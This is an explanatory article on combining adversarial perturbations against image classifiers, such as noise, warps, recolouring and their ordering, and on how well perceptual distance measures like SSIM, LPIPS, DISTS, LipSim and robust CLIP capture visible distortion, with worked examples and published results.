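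### Reachable pictures and attack strength

Neither theorem proves that a combination is the better attack. As Jordan and colleagues point out, loosening a threat model can never weaken the best attack within it, because everything allowed before is still allowed. Raising the noise bound from 8 to 16 also adds new pictures and strengthens the attack, but it makes the noise easier to see. The same could be true of adding a warp to noise. The theorems also don't show whether the network mislabels any of the new pictures.

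A fair comparison between combined and single attacks has to use images that look equally distorted. For example, the combination might get a tighter bound on each type of perturbation than an attack that uses only one. Experiments can then test whether the combination still fools the network more often, but they need a way to measure how distorted an image looks.

A larger set of allowed images can weaken an attack in practice, because the search may miss the most effective one. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network against recolouring combined with noise. It kept 2.7% accuracy under StAdv alone, which warps the image, but 4.6% under StAdv, recolouring and noise together. A perfect search would have lowered accuracy to 2.7% or less under the combined attack, because that attack can use the same warps without recolouring or noise.

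### Whether the order matters

Some pairs of changes give different results depending on their order. Take a pixel with value 0.5, a brightness change of +0.2 and a contrast factor of 1.3. Brightening first gives (0.5 + 0.2) × 1.3 = 0.91, while changing the contrast first gives 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.2 = 0.85. The gap is 0.06, or about 15 of the 255 steps. It equals the brightness change times the amount by which the contrast factor exceeds 1, so it shrinks quickly when both are small. With a brightness change of 0.02 and a factor of 1.03, the gap is 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, or less than a sixth of a step.

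For noise and flow, warping first gives the attacker slightly more freedom. Warping a noisy picture gives the same result as warping the original and then adding a warped copy of the noise. Each value in that copy is an average of nearby noise values, so it stays within the bound of 8, and the attacker could have added it after the warp. But adding noise before the warp can't always match the result of adding it afterwards. If the attacker first adds noise that alternates between +8 and −8 from one pixel to the next, a half-pixel shift averages it to zero.

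Jordan and colleagues nevertheless add the noise first in their main combination. They report that layer order did not significantly affect the attack's strength, but they give no figures.

Hsiung and colleagues found a clear effect when they combined noise with one other change at a time, in both orders, on an ImageNet network trained against L-infinity noise. The attack success rates were as follows.

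| Other change | Noise last | Noise first |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 49.1% |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 52.5% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% |

The brightness result is the most informative. Adding 0.2 to every pixel before adding noise gives the same result as adding it afterwards, except for clipping at black and white, so both orders can otherwise produce the same images. Most of the gap of more than 5 points therefore probably comes from the search.

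Hsiung and colleagues optimise one type of perturbation at a time. They take ten gradient steps on its parameters, hold them fixed, and move on to the next type. If they fit the noise last, they fit it to the picture that the network will receive, rather than to one that the brightness change will then alter. Noise has a separate parameter for every pixel value and brightness has only one, so it makes sense that fitting the noise last works better.

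### Learning the order

Six types can go in 720 different orders. Hsiung and colleagues avoid trying them all by learning a good order for each attack. An order has no gradient, because one cannot move a type slightly earlier, so they replace it with a table of weights that can change smoothly. The table has a row for each position and a column for each type. The entries are never negative, and every row and column adds up to 1, which makes it a doubly stochastic matrix. For example:

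| | Hue | Rotation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Position 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Position 3 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

An actual order would have a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere.

To blend the images, the method starts at position 1 of the table, where it applies each perturbation type separately to the original image and averages the results with the weights 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. It then applies each type to that average and blends the results with the weights in the next row, repeating this for each remaining row. Finally, it computes the gradient of the final blend's loss with respect to every entry in the table and raises the entries that increase the loss.

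After this update, the rows and columns no longer add up to 1. The method exponentiates the entries to make them positive and then applies Sinkhorn normalisation, which divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats. Suppose the table for two types has rows (4, 1) and (2, 3). Dividing by the row sums gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). Dividing by the column sums then gives about (0.67, 0.25) and (0.33, 0.75). Further rounds bring the table close to (0.71, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.71), where every row and column adds up to 1. Hsiung and colleagues use 20 rounds.

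To get an actual order from the table, the attack uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, which finds the order with the highest total weight that uses each type once. Taking the largest entry in each row of the three-type table would select hue twice and leave out rotation. The algorithm gives hue, rotation, noise, with a total of 0.50 + 0.35 + 0.55 = 1.40. The attack optimises the parameters in this order, updates the table and tries again, for at most five rounds.

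On average, the learned order raised the attack success rate over a random order by 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet. In the published algorithm, the random version also draws a new order for each round, so extra attempts alone should not explain the gain. The gain varied widely. On one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the learned order raised the success rate of an attack with four colour changes and rotation from 51.1% to 68.3%. When the attack also included noise, it fooled the same network every time with either kind of order.

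Jordan and colleagues may have seen so little effect because they update all the layers together, so the early layers can adjust to the later ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Hsiung and colleagues also tried joint updates on CIFAR-10, and their published success rates still show an average gain of about 9 points from the learned order.

Their joint search was weak, though. With noise among the six types, it fooled the ordinary networks only 81% to 92% of the time, although noise alone fools them every time. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that optimising more variables at once makes the search harder. Their main tests use ten steps per type, while Jordan and colleagues run at least 100 joint updates. A longer search might have found good parameters for almost any order of the perturbations.

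The size of the changes probably also affects how much their order matters. Larger changes give results that differ more between orders, and clipping adds to this, because a strong brightening can turn several light shades into the same white before the next change is applied. Hsiung and colleagues combine up to six types of change and allow large colour changes, while Jordan and colleagues combine fewer types with mostly tighter limits. The two findings are compatible if order matters little for slight changes and a long joint search, and more for large changes or a short search. The result from Jordan and colleagues is then more relevant to attacks meant to go unnoticed, but it would be more convincing with numbers.

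### Combining attack algorithms

Some papers use similar terms for combining several search algorithms, as AutoAttack does, rather than several kinds of change. PGD and similar algorithms all add noise, so running several of them may find a better adversarial image within the same norm ball, but it does not add warps or colour changes to the threat model.

*Composite Adversarial Attacks*, a 2021 paper by Mao and colleagues, searches for good combinations of attacks with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidates, discards the weaker ones, and makes new ones by altering and mixing the rest. According to Hsiung and colleagues, the search covers L2 attacks, L-infinity attacks and a set of image corruptions, but handles each group separately and cannot combine all of them in one attack.

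Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, replace this choice between attacks with a weighted average. Their pool contains ten noise attacks, including PGD, and an option that returns the picture unchanged. The method works in stages. In each stage, it runs every attack in the pool on the current picture, averages the resulting pictures, and passes the average to the next stage:

```
output of stage j = sum over attacks i of  w(j, i) × (picture made by attack i)

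w(j, i) = exp(α(j, i)) / sum over attacks k of exp(α(j, k))
```

The softmax formula for w turns any set of numbers α into positive weights that add up to 1. For three attacks with α = (1, 0, 0), the weights are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If the attacks change a pixel to 108, 92 and 100, the stage outputs about 103.

The method learns the numbers α by lowering a loss with two terms:

```
loss = 1.3 × (probability of the correct class) + 1.0 × (1 − SSIM)
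```

SSIM is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures, so the loss rewards both fooling the network and keeping the picture close to the original. Nafi and colleagues learn the weights on batches of pictures over 100 rounds and reuse them for new pictures. A three-stage version has only 33 weights, whereas a combination attack such as noise with flow optimises thousands of parameters afresh for each picture. DASH also optimises parameters for each picture, but it does so within the individual attacks, whose settings stay fixed.

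The learned weights depend on each attack's objective. The supplement to *DASH* shows that the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is designed to find a small L2 change, gets a large weight at first and a smaller one after training. In the version used in *DASH*, the attack's objective does little to push the image further once the network mislabels it. The loss used to train the weights keeps falling as the probability of the correct class falls, so training gives more weight to attacks that lower that probability further.

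Nafi and colleagues think that several stages help the search escape poor local solutions, but the stages may also allow larger changes. Averaging pictures from one L-infinity ball gives another picture in the same ball, so a single stage cannot exceed the ball's limit if all its attacks share that ball. But the supplement to *DASH* describes the projection as centred on the picture being attacked. If each stage centres a new ball with a radius of 7 steps on the picture it receives, three stages can move a pixel by up to 21 steps. On one CIFAR-100 network, the average attack success rate rose from 52% with one stage to 99% with two, while SSIM fell from 0.98 to 0.95. Some of the gain may therefore come from the larger change.

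DASH's average resembles the blend that Hsiung and colleagues use to learn an order for the perturbation types, but they then discard the blend and apply the types one after another. The difference matters for warps and rotations because averaging a picture with a rotated copy makes every outline appear twice, whereas averaging two noisy copies produces another noisy copy.

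## Measuring how different two images look

A fair comparison of attacks needs a measure of how distorted each picture looks, and pixel norms measure this poorly. Two widely used alternatives are SSIM, which compares the brightness and pattern of small patches, and LPIPS, which compares how a neural network responds to the two pictures. LPIPS matches people's judgements better, but an attacker can drastically change the LPIPS score with noise that people hardly see.

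### SSIM

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares patches at the same position in two pictures and averages the scores over the whole picture. For two patches x and y, Nafi and colleagues give the formula as:

```
            (2 μx μy + c1) (2 σxy + c2)
SSIM  =  ---------------------------------
         (μx² + μy² + c1) (σx² + σy² + c2)
```

Here μ is the mean pixel value of a patch and σ² is its variance. The covariance σxy is high when the two patches are bright and dark in the same places. The small constants c1 and c2 keep the formula stable when a denominator is close to zero. The formula gives identical patches a score of 1.

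Take a patch of four grey pixels with values (100, 120, 140, 160), which has a mean of 130 and a variance of 500. One attacker adds 8 to every pixel. The mean rises to 138, while the variance and the covariance with the original stay at 500. Leaving out the constants, which hardly matter here, the score is

```
2 × 130 × 138 / (130² + 138²)  ×  2 × 500 / (500 + 500)  =  0.998
```

Another attacker adds 8 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 8 from the other two, giving (108, 112, 148, 152). The mean stays at 130, the variance falls to 404 and the covariance is 420, so the SSIM score is 840/904, or 0.93. Both changes have an L-infinity size of 8 and an L2 size of 16, but the even brightening is much milder by SSIM.

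The same alternating noise lowers the score far more on a flat patch where every pixel is 130. The original patch has no variance, so the covariance is zero and the score is c2 / (64 + c2). At a common setting of c2, about 58.5, the score is 0.48. This roughly fits human vision, because people notice noise more easily in a plain sky than in grass.

SSIM works less well for warps. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 100 and 160, and an attacker shifts it by one pixel. Every bright pixel is now where a dark one was, so the covariance is −900 while both variances are 900, and the score is close to −1. A person would probably not notice the shift. Wang and Simoncelli developed a variant called CW-SSIM in 2005 to be less sensitive to such movements (described in Ghildyal and Liu, 2023, *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*).

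### LPIPS

Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) in 2018. They reasoned that networks trained to classify photographs respond to edges, textures and shapes, so two pictures that look alike should produce similar responses. A network processes a picture in layers, and each layer outputs a grid of positions. Each position has one number, called an activation, for each channel, and each channel responds roughly to one kind of pattern.

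In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi compute the distance in four steps:

1. Run both pictures through the network and record the activations of each layer.
2. At each position, divide the activations by their length, so that their squares add up to 1.
3. Divide each layer's activations by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
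4. Join all the results for a picture into one long list, and take the Euclidean (L2) distance between the two lists.

For example, suppose a network has one layer with two positions and two channels. The original picture gives activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8), and the attacked picture gives (4, 3) and (12, 16). Step 2 turns the original's activations into (0.6, 0.8) at both positions, and the attacked picture's into (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The second position adds nothing to the distance, because its activations doubled but kept the same proportions. The first position differs by (0.2, −0.2). Dividing by the square root of 2 gives about (0.14, −0.14), and the LPIPS distance is the length of this vector, 0.2.

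The original version by Zhang and colleagues differs in two ways. It multiplies each channel by a weight learned from human judgements, and it adds up squared differences without taking the square root at the end. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, write it as:

```
d(x, x0) = sum over layers j of
           1 / (width × height) × sum over positions of
           [ length of  w_j × (activations of x − activations of x0) ]²
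```

If the two channels in the example have weights of 1 and 0.5, the distance is (0.2² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.025, an eighth of the earlier value for the same two pictures. If both weights were 1, the distance would be 0.04, the square of the earlier 0.2. With learned weights, no fixed rule converts one version of the distance into the other. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the weights because computing them requires a collection of human judgements, and because Zhang and colleagues had found that LPIPS works well without them.

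LPIPS distances also depend on the network used to compute them. Laidlaw and colleagues found that, on ImageNet photographs, AlexNet, a small classifier from 2012, tended to give distances about twice as large as the newer ResNet-50 did. An LPIPS distance of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the formula and the network.

### Choosing the closer of two pictures

The weights in the original LPIPS come from a collection of human judgements called BAPPS. People saw a reference patch with two distorted versions of it and chose the version that looked more like the reference, a task known as a two-alternative forced choice. The distortions included traditional ones and the output of programs that sharpen, colour or enlarge pictures. A measure does well on this test if it gives the smaller distance to the version that people chose.

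Ghildyal and Liu report scores of 63.2% for L2, 63.1% for SSIM and 69.8% for LPIPS with AlexNet. The scores are low partly because people often disagreed with each other. On the 12,227 of 36,344 examples where everyone chose the same version, L2 matched people 79.7% of the time, SSIM 80.8% and LPIPS 92.4%. LPIPS is clearly better than L2 at this task, while SSIM is hardly better.

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed, however, needs to know at what distance people begin to notice a change. The people in this test could usually see that both versions were distorted, and they only had to say which was closer to the original. A measure might therefore rank visible distortions correctly without showing that distance.

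### Noticing a difference

Laidlaw and colleagues tested directly whether people notice attacks, in the study that supplied the earlier figures for StAdv and ReColorAdv. Workers recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw a photograph and an attacked copy of it in random order. Each image appeared for one second, with a blank screen for 250 milliseconds between the two. The worker then said whether the images were the same or different. Zhang and colleagues had used the same procedure in their work on LPIPS.

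The study covered seven attacks at three bounds each, and each attack targeted a network trained to resist it. The attacks included noise, StAdv, ReColorAdv, one that alters the frequency components JPEG compression uses, and two, PPGD and LPA, that limit the LPIPS distance itself. When a pair showed the same picture twice, workers called it different 4.1% of the time. The share of "different" answers for each attack was as follows.

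| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise (2, 4, 8 steps of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 noise (600, 1,200, 2,400 on a 0–255 scale) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG (0.0625, 0.125, 0.25) | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv (0.025, 0.05, 0.1) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv (0.03, 0.06, 0.12) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

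Most attacks are nearly invisible at the small bounds, where people reported a difference 6% to 8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for identical pictures. Laidlaw and colleagues' claim that bounds with the same size label are similarly noticeable across attacks is only loosely true. At the medium bound, the rate ranges from 9% for PPGD to 42% for ReColorAdv.

The paper gives two inconsistent sizes for the study. It mentions about 1,000 answers for each of the 21 combinations of attack and bound, which would make about 21,000, but then gives a total of 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The slides that accompany *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* give 21,000, which is probably right because it matches the count per combination.

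Laidlaw and colleagues then computed the average LPIPS distance for each attack and bound, and compared it with the share of "different" answers. With AlexNet, the correlation was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This was the highest of the networks they tried, slightly ahead of ResNet-50. Even LPIPS with an untrained network correlated better with the answers than L2 did.

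The correlation for L2 in the slides is 0.88, which is high for a measure that handles warps and recolouring so badly. With only 21 points, the advantage of LPIPS is uncertain. If the points were independent, a rough 95% interval would be 0.86 to 0.98 for LPIPS and 0.72 to 0.95 for L2. Three points come from each attack, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Using several bounds for each attack also makes a high correlation easier to reach, because loosening the bound increases almost any distance and makes the change easier to see.

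A correlation between averages also doesn't show how well LPIPS works for single pictures. Suppose attack A produces two pictures at LPIPS distances of 0.2 and 0.4, and 20% of people notice the first change and nobody notices the second. Attack B produces two pictures at 0.5 and 0.7, and 60% notice the first change and 20% notice the second. The average distance is 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, and on average 10% of people notice A's changes and 40% notice B's. The attack with the larger average distance is easier to notice, but within each attack the picture with the larger distance is harder to notice. The published averages don't rule out this pattern, and a threat model needs a measure that works for each picture because it defines what the attacker may submit for each one.

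The table contains some evidence of this problem. PPGD and LPA both had an AlexNet LPIPS limit of 0.5 at the medium bound, yet workers noticed LPA 27% of the time and PPGD 9%. PPGD may have stayed further below the limit, which would explain part of the gap. In any case, 0.5 is not a clear threshold of visibility. *R-LPIPS* nevertheless cites this work for the claim that people can see a difference above 0.5, and applies that threshold to distances it defines with the squared, weighted formula.

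### How an attacker can fool the measures

LPIPS depends on a neural network, which adversarial examples can fool. It may assign a large distance to two images that look the same, so a limit on LPIPS would forbid some changes that nobody would see. It may also assign a small distance to images that look different, and the limit would then permit changes that anyone would see.

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, produced both failures on 30 photographs. For the first, they made changes that were small both to the eye and in L2 distance, while pushing the LPIPS distance as high as they could. It reached 1.74 times the average distance between different photographs in the collection with the SqueezeNet network and 3.12 times with VGG, so LPIPS rated two nearly identical pictures as less alike than two unrelated ones. For the second, they pulled a photograph towards an unrelated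 picture while holding its LPIPS distance from the original fixed. The resulting pictures looked very different from the original.

Ghildyal and Liu measured the first kind of failure on a much larger scale, using the 12,227 BAPPS examples on which people agreed. In each example, they took the distorted version that the measure rated closer to the reference and tried to change it so that the measure rated the other version closer. Their PGD attack ran for at most 30 iterations and could change each pixel value by just under 4 of the 255 steps. A second attack changed a single pixel of the 64 by 64 patch and used only the measure's output. The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, give the share of all examples that the measure ranked correctly both before and after the attack.

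| Measure | Matches people, no attack | After PGD | After changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 60.5% | 45.2% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 37.5% | 66.2% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 20.4% | 16.7% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 10.5% | 30.8% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 72.4% | 30.6% |

LPIPS with AlexNet scores best without an attack but is among the worst under PGD. The PGD changes that reversed a correct ranking averaged only about 1.3 steps per pixel value (root mean square). Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were hard to see, but did not ask a panel of people.

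DISTS also uses a neural network and withstands PGD much better. *Multi-Objective Optimization for Synthetic-to-Real Style Transfer* (2026) explains that it compares the means, variances and covariances of the network's activations. It therefore resembles SSIM applied to activations instead of pixels. Because these statistics cover a whole layer, they may be harder to shift with faint noise than activations compared position by position. But DISTS's advantage does not extend to every attack, since the one-pixel attack reversed two thirds of its correct rankings.

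The low resolution of the patches explains only part of the weakness. On a second collection, PGD reversed 85% of the correct AlexNet LPIPS rankings at 64 by 64 pixels and 73% at 256 by 256. For DISTS, it reversed 12% and 4%, respectively.

Combination attacks also work against these measures. Ghildyal and Liu used StAdv to find warps that reversed rankings by AlexNet LPIPS. They kept 2,726 cases where the warp was hard to see and tested the same pictures on other measures. They also attacked AlexNet LPIPS with 10 or 20 steps of PGD, and with a warp followed by 10 steps of PGD. The table shows the share of correct rankings that each attack reversed.

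| Measure | Warp | PGD, 10 steps | Warp + PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 4% | 11% | 16% | 21% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 6% | 19% | 28% | 35% |
| DISTS | 6% | 13% | 21% | 24% |
| E-LPIPS | 21% | 21% | 26% | 26% |

Adding noise to the warp made the attack stronger but also changed the image more. The average pixel difference was 1.6 intensity levels for the warp, 1.3 for 10 iterations of PGD, and 2.2 for the two together. Running PGD for 20 iterations without the warp matched or beat the combination on all four measures. The experiment shows that the effects of warps and noise add up, but not that combining them is better than using more noise.

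### Averaging and adversarial training

E-LPIPS was an early attempt to make LPIPS harder to attack. Kettunen and colleagues apply many random transformations to the two pictures and average the LPIPS distances, so an attacker has to find a change that works under all of them. In their second test, where the attack pulls a photograph towards an unrelated one, the picture moved about five times as far from the original in L2 distance under plain LPIPS as under E-LPIPS. Averaging requires more computation, and it did not help against the warps in the last table, which reversed 21% of correct rankings for E-LPIPS but only 6% for LPIPS with VGG. Before the attack in that test, E-LPIPS ranked 90% of the 2,726 cases correctly, compared with 92% for LPIPS with SqueezeNet and 85% with VGG, so averaging does not seem to reduce agreement with people much.

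R-LPIPS uses adversarial training. Ghazanfari and colleagues learn the channel weights from BAPPS as Zhang and colleagues did, but attack one of the two distorted versions at each training step:

```
minimise over the weights w:
    max over small δ of  loss( d_w(x, x0 + δ),  d_w(x, x1),  human choice )
```

The full version also trains a small network that turns the two distances into a predicted choice. With no attack, average agreement with people across the six distortion types in BAPPS was 69.8% for LPIPS and 69.2% for R-LPIPS. Most of the loss came from the traditional distortions, where agreement was 74.6% for LPIPS and 70.9% for R-LPIPS. Under an L-infinity attack on one of the distorted versions, agreement was higher for R-LPIPS (62.4%) than for LPIPS (59.9%). When the attack changed both versions, agreement was 62.5% for R-LPIPS and 58.7% for LPIPS.

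Those gains are small, and the attack in *R-LPIPS* may have been too weak to measure them properly. Ghildyal and Liu reversed 78% of the correct AlexNet LPIPS rankings, on examples that should have been the hardest to reverse because everyone agreed on them. The *R-LPIPS* attack had a bound at least as large, but lowered the LPIPS score by only about 10 points. A stronger attack might have revealed a bigger difference between the two measures or made both fail.

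Ghazanfari and colleagues also searched for noise of at most 0.05 per pixel value that made the distance as large as possible. The LPIPS distance ended up above 0.5 for nearly every picture in their test set, while the R-LPIPS distance stayed well below that, even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS directly. Some of this gap may come from a difference in scale, because the two measures have different weights. Halving every weight would cut every distance to a quarter without making the measure any more robust. Dividing each distance by the typical distance between unrelated pictures, as Kettunen and colleagues did, would make the comparison fairer.

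### A distance with a guarantee

Adversarial training does not prove that a stronger attack will fail. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) designed a measure that comes with such a proof. They started from DreamSim, a newer measure that runs each picture through three large networks and joins the outputs into one list of numbers, called an embedding. The DreamSim distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. DreamSim's human judgements come from NIGHTS, a collection in which people chose between computer-generated pictures that differ in pose, perspective, shape or the number of objects. DreamSim is as easy to fool as LPIPS. In one set of examples, the DreamSim distance between an original and its nearly identical attacked copy was the same as the distance between the original and a picture of something else.

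LipSim replaces the three networks with a single network f that is 1-Lipschitz, which means that moving the input by some L2 distance never moves the output by more than that distance. If every embedding also has length 1, the guarantee takes one line:

```
| d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y) |  =  | ( f(x) − f(x + δ) ) · f(y) |
                           ≤  length of ( f(x) − f(x + δ) )
                           ≤  L2 size of δ
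```

So a change to the picture with an L2 size of 0.1 can change the distance by at most 0.1.

A similar argument covers the ranking of two candidates, a and b, by their distance from a reference picture. The ranking cannot change as long as the change to the reference has an L2 size smaller than

```
radius = ( difference between the two distances ) / ( length of f(a) − f(b) )
```

If the distances are 0.5 and 0.3 and the candidates' embeddings are 0.8 apart, the radius is (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.25. Computing the radius takes almost no extra work, whereas earlier methods with guarantees needed many random samples for each picture and gave very loose bounds.

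DreamSim's own networks are not 1-Lipschitz, so Ghazanfari and colleagues built LipSim from layers that are. They trained it on ImageNet to copy DreamSim's embeddings, then tuned it on NIGHTS. LipSim's last step shortens each embedding to length 1, which preserves the 1-Lipschitz property only if the embedding was at least that long. LipSim returns no result for shorter embeddings, but none occurred on NIGHTS.

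The guarantee covers only very small changes. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each by 1/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.5, and changing each by 8/255 gives about 12. The distance can never exceed 2, so the first guarantee adds no information about changes with an L2 size above 2. Most warps and colour changes are larger than that, so the proof does not extend to them.

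The guarantee also comes with weaker agreement with human judgments on unattacked images. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found that both R-LPIPS and LipSim lose a significant amount of this agreement, and they doubt that either is useful in practice.

### Robust networks that agree better with people

The approach of Croce and colleagues avoids this loss. They use CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions, and take the distance between two picture embeddings as the measure. Before that, they make the picture network robust by further training on ImageNet, using a method called FARE. For each picture x it minimises:

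```
max over δ within 4/255 of   [ length of ( φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ) ) ]²
```

Here φ_orig is the original network and φ is the copy being trained. Training keeps φ's embedding of an attacked picture close to φ_orig's embedding of the clean one. It uses no labels, captions or human judgements of similarity, so it also works for DINO, a network that learns from pictures alone.

The table shows how often each measure matched people's choices. The attacks changed the reference image by at most 4/255 per value (L-infinity) or by an L2 norm of 3.

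| Network | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, L-infinity | NIGHTS, L2 | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 85.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP after FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO after FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

Agreement with people on clean pictures rose for both networks and on both collections, even though robust classifiers normally lose accuracy on such pictures. One plausible reason is that the training removes sensitivity to faint patterns that people ignore. A different training method, which uses the ImageNet class names, gave CLIP almost the same agreement on clean NIGHTS pictures and 79.1% agreement under the L-infinity attack. After further tuning on NIGHTS, the robust CLIP measures performed about as well as DreamSim and remained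 much harder to fool. The robustness also carried over to L2 noise, which the training had not included.

The improvement is large, but not enough for a perceptual threat model. On BAPPS, whose distortions are closer to an attacker's, the robust networks matched people in only 20% to 24% of cases under the L-infinity attack, far below the 50% expected from guessing. NIGHTS is easier for them, but its task is to judge which of two clearly different pictures is more like a third, so a high score there is little evidence that they can predict whether people would notice a slight warp. Both attacks also used noise, so a warp or a recolouring might still fool these networks, just as it fools classifiers trained against noise.

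### Using several measures

Recent papers on attacks often report several measures together, since each can fail to reflect a visible difference. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares two versions of an attack at the same bound. SSIM was about 0.96 for both, but LPIPS was 0.24 for one and 0.38 for the other, which the paper describes as more visible. But the paper also found that LPIPS distances were low for JPEG compression even when it left significant artefacts.

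The best measure also depends on the kind of picture. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim give a smaller distance between two crops of the same texture than between a real crop and a computer-generated one. Over 10,000 random pairs for each comparison, DreamSim did so most consistently.

A good score is also less informative if the attack's objective included that measure. Nafi and colleagues trained DASH to keep SSIM high, so its SSIM advantage of about 11 points out of 100 over a rival attack is partly expected. Its LPIPS advantage of about 0.015 is more informative because DASH did not optimise LPIPS in those tests. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of image quality, on the grounds that single measures can disagree and that attackers can target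 them. Using nine makes it harder for an attack to score well by exploiting one, but several of them rely on similar neural networks and may share weaknesses.

The most direct check is to ask people. Fazlija (2025) tested three colour attacks and three attacks based on diffusion models (a type of image generator) with 346 participants, and people noticed the changes from all six. GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, consistently detected the altered images for four of the six attacks. Fazlija recommends it only as a preliminary test.

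## How strong combination attacks are at a given perceptual distortion

In experiments from 2019, adding a slight warp to noise fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier much more often than noise alone, and the attacked pictures were slightly less distorted, as measured by LPIPS and SSIM. The networks were small and far less robust than today's best, and neither of the two teams that measured combination attacks this way showed the combined pictures to people. Part of the extra strength comes from giving the attacker a second budget, but experiments that split one budget between two kinds of change suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

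### Noise and flow on CIFAR-10

Jordan and colleagues started from ResNet32, a small network that labelled about 92% of unaltered test images correctly. They trained versions of it against different attacks and ran every attack on every version. The limits were 8 steps for noise, 1.6 pixels for flow, 7.5 degrees for rotation and 3.2 pixels for translation. They also attacked an ImageNet network, but focused on CIFAR-10 because ImageNet networks failed under even the most basic attacks. The table shows the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

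| Network trained against | No attack | Rotation + translation | Noise | Flow | Noise + rotation + translation | Noise + flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.40 | 56.02 | 0.00 | 1.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noise | 81.28 | 58.91 | 38.14 | 14.02 | 18.70 | 5.42 |
| Flow | 83.62 | 71.41 | 0.36 | 23.90 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Noise + rotation + translation | 83.53 | 70.27 | 34.29 | 16.05 | 28.24 | 4.97 |
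| Noise + flow | 82.07 | 63.98 | 36.71 | 24.30 | 24.82 | 9.74 |

The network trained against noise kept 38.14% accuracy under noise, but only 5.42% when the attacker could also warp the picture. Training against both raised this to 9.74%, the highest of any network against that attack. Rotation and translation were weak on their own, but adding them to noise cut the noise-trained network's accuracy by about half, to 18.70%.

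Training against noise also gave some protection against flow. The noise-trained network kept 14.02% accuracy under flow, compared with 1.75% for the ordinary network. The flow-trained network kept almost no accuracy under noise.

The experiment did not test an attacker who tries noise and flow separately on each picture and submits whichever works, which would have been a useful comparison. If surviving noise and surviving flow were unrelated, this attacker would reduce the noise-trained network's accuracy to about 6.6% (38.14 × 14.02 / 81.28), not much higher than the 5.42% under the combined attack. However, Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that most pictures survive either every type of perturbation or none, at least on networks trained against several types. The real figure is therefore probably closer to 14%, which would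 give the combined attack a clear advantage.

Jordan and colleagues also claim that the best defence against any attack is a network trained against that attack only. Their table contradicts this for flow, where the network trained on noise and flow kept 24.30% accuracy and the flow-trained one kept 23.90%. That gap is too small to matter much, but Laidlaw and Feizi, using the same architecture and software, found a larger exception for noise. Under noise, their noise-trained network kept 30.6% accuracy, and the one trained on noise and flow kept 35.4%. The two teams' noise-trained networks also differ by more than 7 points, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence for or against the claim.

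### Attacks at similar distortion

The combined attacks had looser limits overall, so the figures above don't show whether combining attacks is better than using more noise. Jordan and colleagues therefore measured distortion as well as accuracy. They used the network trained against noise and flow, which they considered their best defended, because undefended networks were too easy to fool for the results to be interpretable. They multiplied LPIPS by 1,000 and 1 − SSIM by 100, and lower numbers mean less distortion on both measures.

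| Noise limit (steps) | Flow limit (pixels) | Accuracy | LPIPS × 1,000 | (1 − SSIM) × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.09% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.30% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28.20% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.81% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 22.03% | 3.45 | 2.57 |
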